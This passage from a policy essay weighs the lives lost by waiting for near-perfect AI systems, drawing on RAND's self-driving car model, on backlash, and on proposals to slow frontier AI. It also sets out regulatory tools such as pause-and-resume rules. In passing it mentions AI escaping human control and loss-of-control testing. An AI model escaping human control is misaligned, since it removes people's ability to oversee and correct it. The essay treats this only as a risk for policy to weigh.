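Honesty about a system's limits may also soften the reaction when it fails. *To get the most out of self-driving cars, tap the brakes* (Barkenbus, 2018) describes "betrayal aversion", in which people react especially badly when a technology falls short of exaggerated promises. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, thinks companies would earn more trust by admitting that remote staff help the cars. Honesty is not guaranteed to prevent a backlash, since disclosure did not protect confidence in the dengue vaccine in the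 Philippines, but it is the only policy that lets people at risk protect themselves.

Backlash also does some good, since a company that fears losing customers has a reason to fix faults before anyone gets hurt. This benefit is easy to miss because nobody sees the incidents that were avoided. If policymakers prevented every backlash, companies might take less care.

Public anger is a poor way to punish a company. Its strength depends on how disturbing an incident looks, and it can also hurt competitors with safer systems, because people generalize one AI system's failure to others (algorithmic transference). Fines and compensation put the cost on the company responsible without making its customers switch.

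Courts work less well for near misses because, as Huber points out, they compensate people who have suffered harm, not those who were only at risk. A car that drives through a work zone and hits nobody might therefore cost its owner nothing in court.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND, estimated how many lives the United States would lose by waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. It compared three policies, which would let people buy the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

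Kalra and Groves ran their model under 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve, how quickly people would adopt them and how much Americans would drive. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the results:

| | Early introduction | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
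| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, or about 10,000 a year. RAND emphasizes that cars learn from driving and so improve faster once many people use them. But the early cars become nearly perfect only five years sooner than the later ones. Much of the difference in deaths must come from adoption, which takes decades and starts 20 years earlier for the early cars.

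In the long run, waiting to introduce self-driving cars did not save more lives under any of the conditions Kalra and Groves tried. This is unsurprising, because if the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day, an earlier start will nearly always save lives, unless it leads to much more driving or makes people use the cars less later on.

#### What the model assumes about backlash

A backlash is the most obvious way an early start could reduce later use. Both scenarios assume a speed of adoption, so crashes can't change it. Kalra acknowledged that a major backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, possibly causing the greatest loss of life of all. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the report's conclusion that a "middle ground" between 10% safer and nearly perfect may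 save the most lives.

The two scenarios can show how likely a backlash would have to be to make waiting the better choice. Suppose that early introduction risks a backlash that ends self-driving cars for good and saves nobody, while waiting avoids this risk entirely. Waiting then saves more lives if the chance of a backlash is above

1 − 580,000 / 1,100,000 ≈ 47%

This assumption strongly favors waiting. A backlash that only delayed the cars until 2040 would leave the country no worse off than if it had waited. At the 2016 death rate, cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of all miles would still be involved in about 3,000 deaths a year, and any of those could also provoke a backlash.

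Barkenbus reaches the opposite conclusion from RAND's modeling. He argues that forcing self-driving cars on a skeptical public could lead to mass rejection, as he thinks happened with nuclear power and genetically modified food. He would first promote features that assist human drivers, such as automatic emergency braking. These would save some lives immediately and help people get used to automation.

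His advice is sensible where driver assistance prevents many of the same crashes, but his examples are weak evidence that a slow start prevents rejection. Germany had used nuclear power for decades when an accident in Japan led it to close its reactors. The Cruise crash, which followed a fast expansion, did not stop Waymo. Waymo's history fits both views because it launched before its cars were perfect, but kept control of its fleet and opened one city at a time instead of selling cars to everyone.

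#### What has happened since

In 2017, RAND's Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that self-driving cars would improve rapidly without widespread use. Waymo's record casts doubt on that assumption. Over its first 50 million or so driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, its crash rate on city streets was far below that of human drivers. This suggests that a small fleet can become much safer than human drivers, at least in ordinary crashes. The case for selling cars that are only 10% safer is therefore weaker than it looked in 2017. Once the cars are much safer, however, keeping the fleet small means more people die in crashes.

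An earlier RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), went further by suggesting that allowing cars slightly less safe than human drivers might save more lives eventually, if the cars improved faster as a result. The benefit would then go to later travelers and the harm to people killed in the meantime, many of them pedestrians who had never chosen the cars. The argument from reversion can't support this policy, because human driving, the fallback, would be safer at first.

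RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless car. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report. Because the scenarios are public, readers can check how the assumptions lead to the result, which is a better safeguard than RAND's assurance alone.

### When the worst failure could be catastrophic

Average rates are a reasonable guide for robotaxis because there are many crashes to count, and each usually harms only a few people. They are much less useful for a system whose worst failure could kill millions. Suppose that an AI system used around the world prevents 10,000 deaths a year but could also cause a disaster that kills 100 million people. Its expected harm exceeds its benefit if the annual chance of disaster is above

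10,000 / 100,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

A regulator could learn almost nothing from ten safe years about whether the yearly chance of disaster was that low. Even if it were 1 in 100, the system would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. The regulator would have to rely on tests, expert judgment and an understanding of how the system works, all of which leave much doubt.

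#### The comparison with nuclear power

A government that halts a useful AI system without considering what people will use instead could repeat a mistake made with nuclear power. Huber complained that US regulators could refuse to license a reactor without considering the economic cost, while coal plants kept polluting. Germany later closed reactors while coal plants were still running.

Sunstein (2003) uses nuclear power as one of many examples against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should block anything that might be dangerous until someone shows it is safe. The principle would forbid both nuclear reactors and the coal plants that replace them, so a government can't use it to choose between the two.

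The comparison with nuclear power is weaker for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Researchers have data from two major reactor accidents and decades of pollution, and even a pessimistic estimate of a reactor accident's death toll is limited. Nobody has comparable data for an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon.

The fallback is also different. When Germany closed a reactor, its electricity had to come from somewhere else. If a government blocks a new AI model, people can keep using the models already on the market, so they don't have to revert to non-AI alternatives. They do lose the improvement the new model would have brought. That loss could be large, for instance if the model would have sped up medical research, but it is harder to measure than deaths from coal smoke.

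#### Proposals to slow frontier AI

In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than policy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. This is screening in Huber's terms, but it concentrates on catastrophic risks, so people could use a model without proof that it never gives bad medical advice.

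Huber's criticism still applies in one respect. Large companies can spread the cost of screening over more sales, so a testing requirement might protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. That is a reason to make the tests cheap or publicly funded, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate what people would lose if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, were delayed. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Under many of his assumptions, even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

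A rough calculation shows that this reasoning doesn't rule out a pause. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. On a simple count of lives, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. Whether it could do that would depend on how researchers used the year.

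The calculation counts only people alive now. If future generations matter as well, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the pause. Bostrom chose the narrower view deliberately. He wrote in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't necessarily endorse it all things considered, but that its implications were worth working out. A critic in the same discussion expected people to quote the result as a case for speed anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

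The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse a risky operation, but other people can't refuse the risk if one company builds a dangerous superintelligence. This matters even to people who accept Bostrom's numbers, because many would take such a gamble for themselves but object to a company taking it for them.

### What regulators and companies can do

#### Restrict only the faulty function

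A narrow restriction, like California's freeway order, lets people keep using the system where it is safer. Similarly, if a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medication, regulators can require it to refuse those questions and refer users to a pharmacist, but still answer other questions.

Restricting an AI system's use works only if the fault is confined to certain uses. Cruise's cars could have dragged someone on any street, so limiting them to particular roads would not have removed that danger. Stopping the whole fleet was reasonable until the company had tested a repair.

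#### Publish comparisons and exposure

Regulators should publish the risk of an AI system next to the risks of what people would probably use instead, all in the same unit. For robotaxis, that would mean injuries per trip in a robotaxi, a private car, an Uber and a bus, with separate figures for people outside the vehicle. An independent body should calculate these figures.

Such figures will probably help regulators more than they reassure the public. Waymo has published safety data for years, yet only 13% of US drivers in the survey cited by the Progressive Policy Institute would trust a self-driving vehicle. In the betting experiments, seeing a model outperform people did not stop participants from abandoning it.

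Companies should also report exposure whenever they report incidents. A robotaxi company could give its mileage by type of road and time of day, with and without passengers. A chatbot company that reports suicides among its users could say how many users it has in each age group and how many conversations mention suicide. Totals for a city or an age group reveal little about how a product works, though companies may object that competitors could learn from them.

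#### Set rules for pausing and resuming

Researchers running a drug trial decide in advance what results would make them stop, and a regulator could do the same for robotaxis. At the Insurance Institute's rates, Waymo would have about 13 police-reportable crashes in 10 million miles, and human drivers would have about 41. If the regulator paused the service at 25 or more crashes in that distance, it would have less than a 1% chance of pausing a fleet that was still as safe as Waymo's, and less than a 1% chance of failing to pause one that had become as dangerous as human drivers. Waymo drove about 70 million miles between February and the end of June 2026, so 10 million miles would take it about three weeks.

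This rule would not have caught the freeway fault, because the November incidents on US 101 involved no collisions. Regulators need a separate rule for dangerous near misses, such as any entry into a closed work zone at speed. They could also face long arguments about which crashes count. Airbag deployments are less ambiguous than police-reportable crashes, but they are rarer, so regulators would take longer to detect a problem if the rule counted only those.

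The conditions for resuming should be just as specific. A numerical target would make it easier to judge whether Waymo has met California's condition for returning to freeways. To show with 95% confidence that its cars fail in fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would have to handle about 3,000 in a row without a failure. It could do this with specialists behind the wheel, as long as the test closures were as varied as real ones.

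A halt should also have a review date, so that it doesn't drag on for years as Japan's HPV vaccine suspension did. On that date, the regulator could extend the halt, but would have to base the decision on the latest evidence about both the system and its fallback.

#### Keep the fallback usable and make it safer

An organization that adopts AI should keep a human service that people can return to, at least until it knows how reliable the AI is. This costs money, because the staff may have little to do while the AI works. Keeping the staff in practice can also mean worse care for some patients. In the invented hospital described earlier, doctors missed 50 growths per 1,000 examinations with AI and 70 without it. If they switched the AI off in one examination in ten, they would miss two more growths per 1,000 overall.

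In return, the practice might prevent the 20 extra misses per 1,000 that the hospital would have if the AI failed after its doctors had lost their skill. This is worthwhile only if the AI is unavailable more than about 9% of the time. Practicing on recorded examinations could be better, since no patient would go without the AI. If it preserved the doctors' skill, it would be a risk-superior solution of the kind Wiener recommends.

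A safer fallback also reduces the harm from any backlash. In the earlier robotaxi example, the backlash added 9 harms because cars caused 5 harms per million trips. If lower speed limits and better roads had cut that rate to 3, the same backlash would have added only 0.6. The improvements would also have protected people who were already driving.
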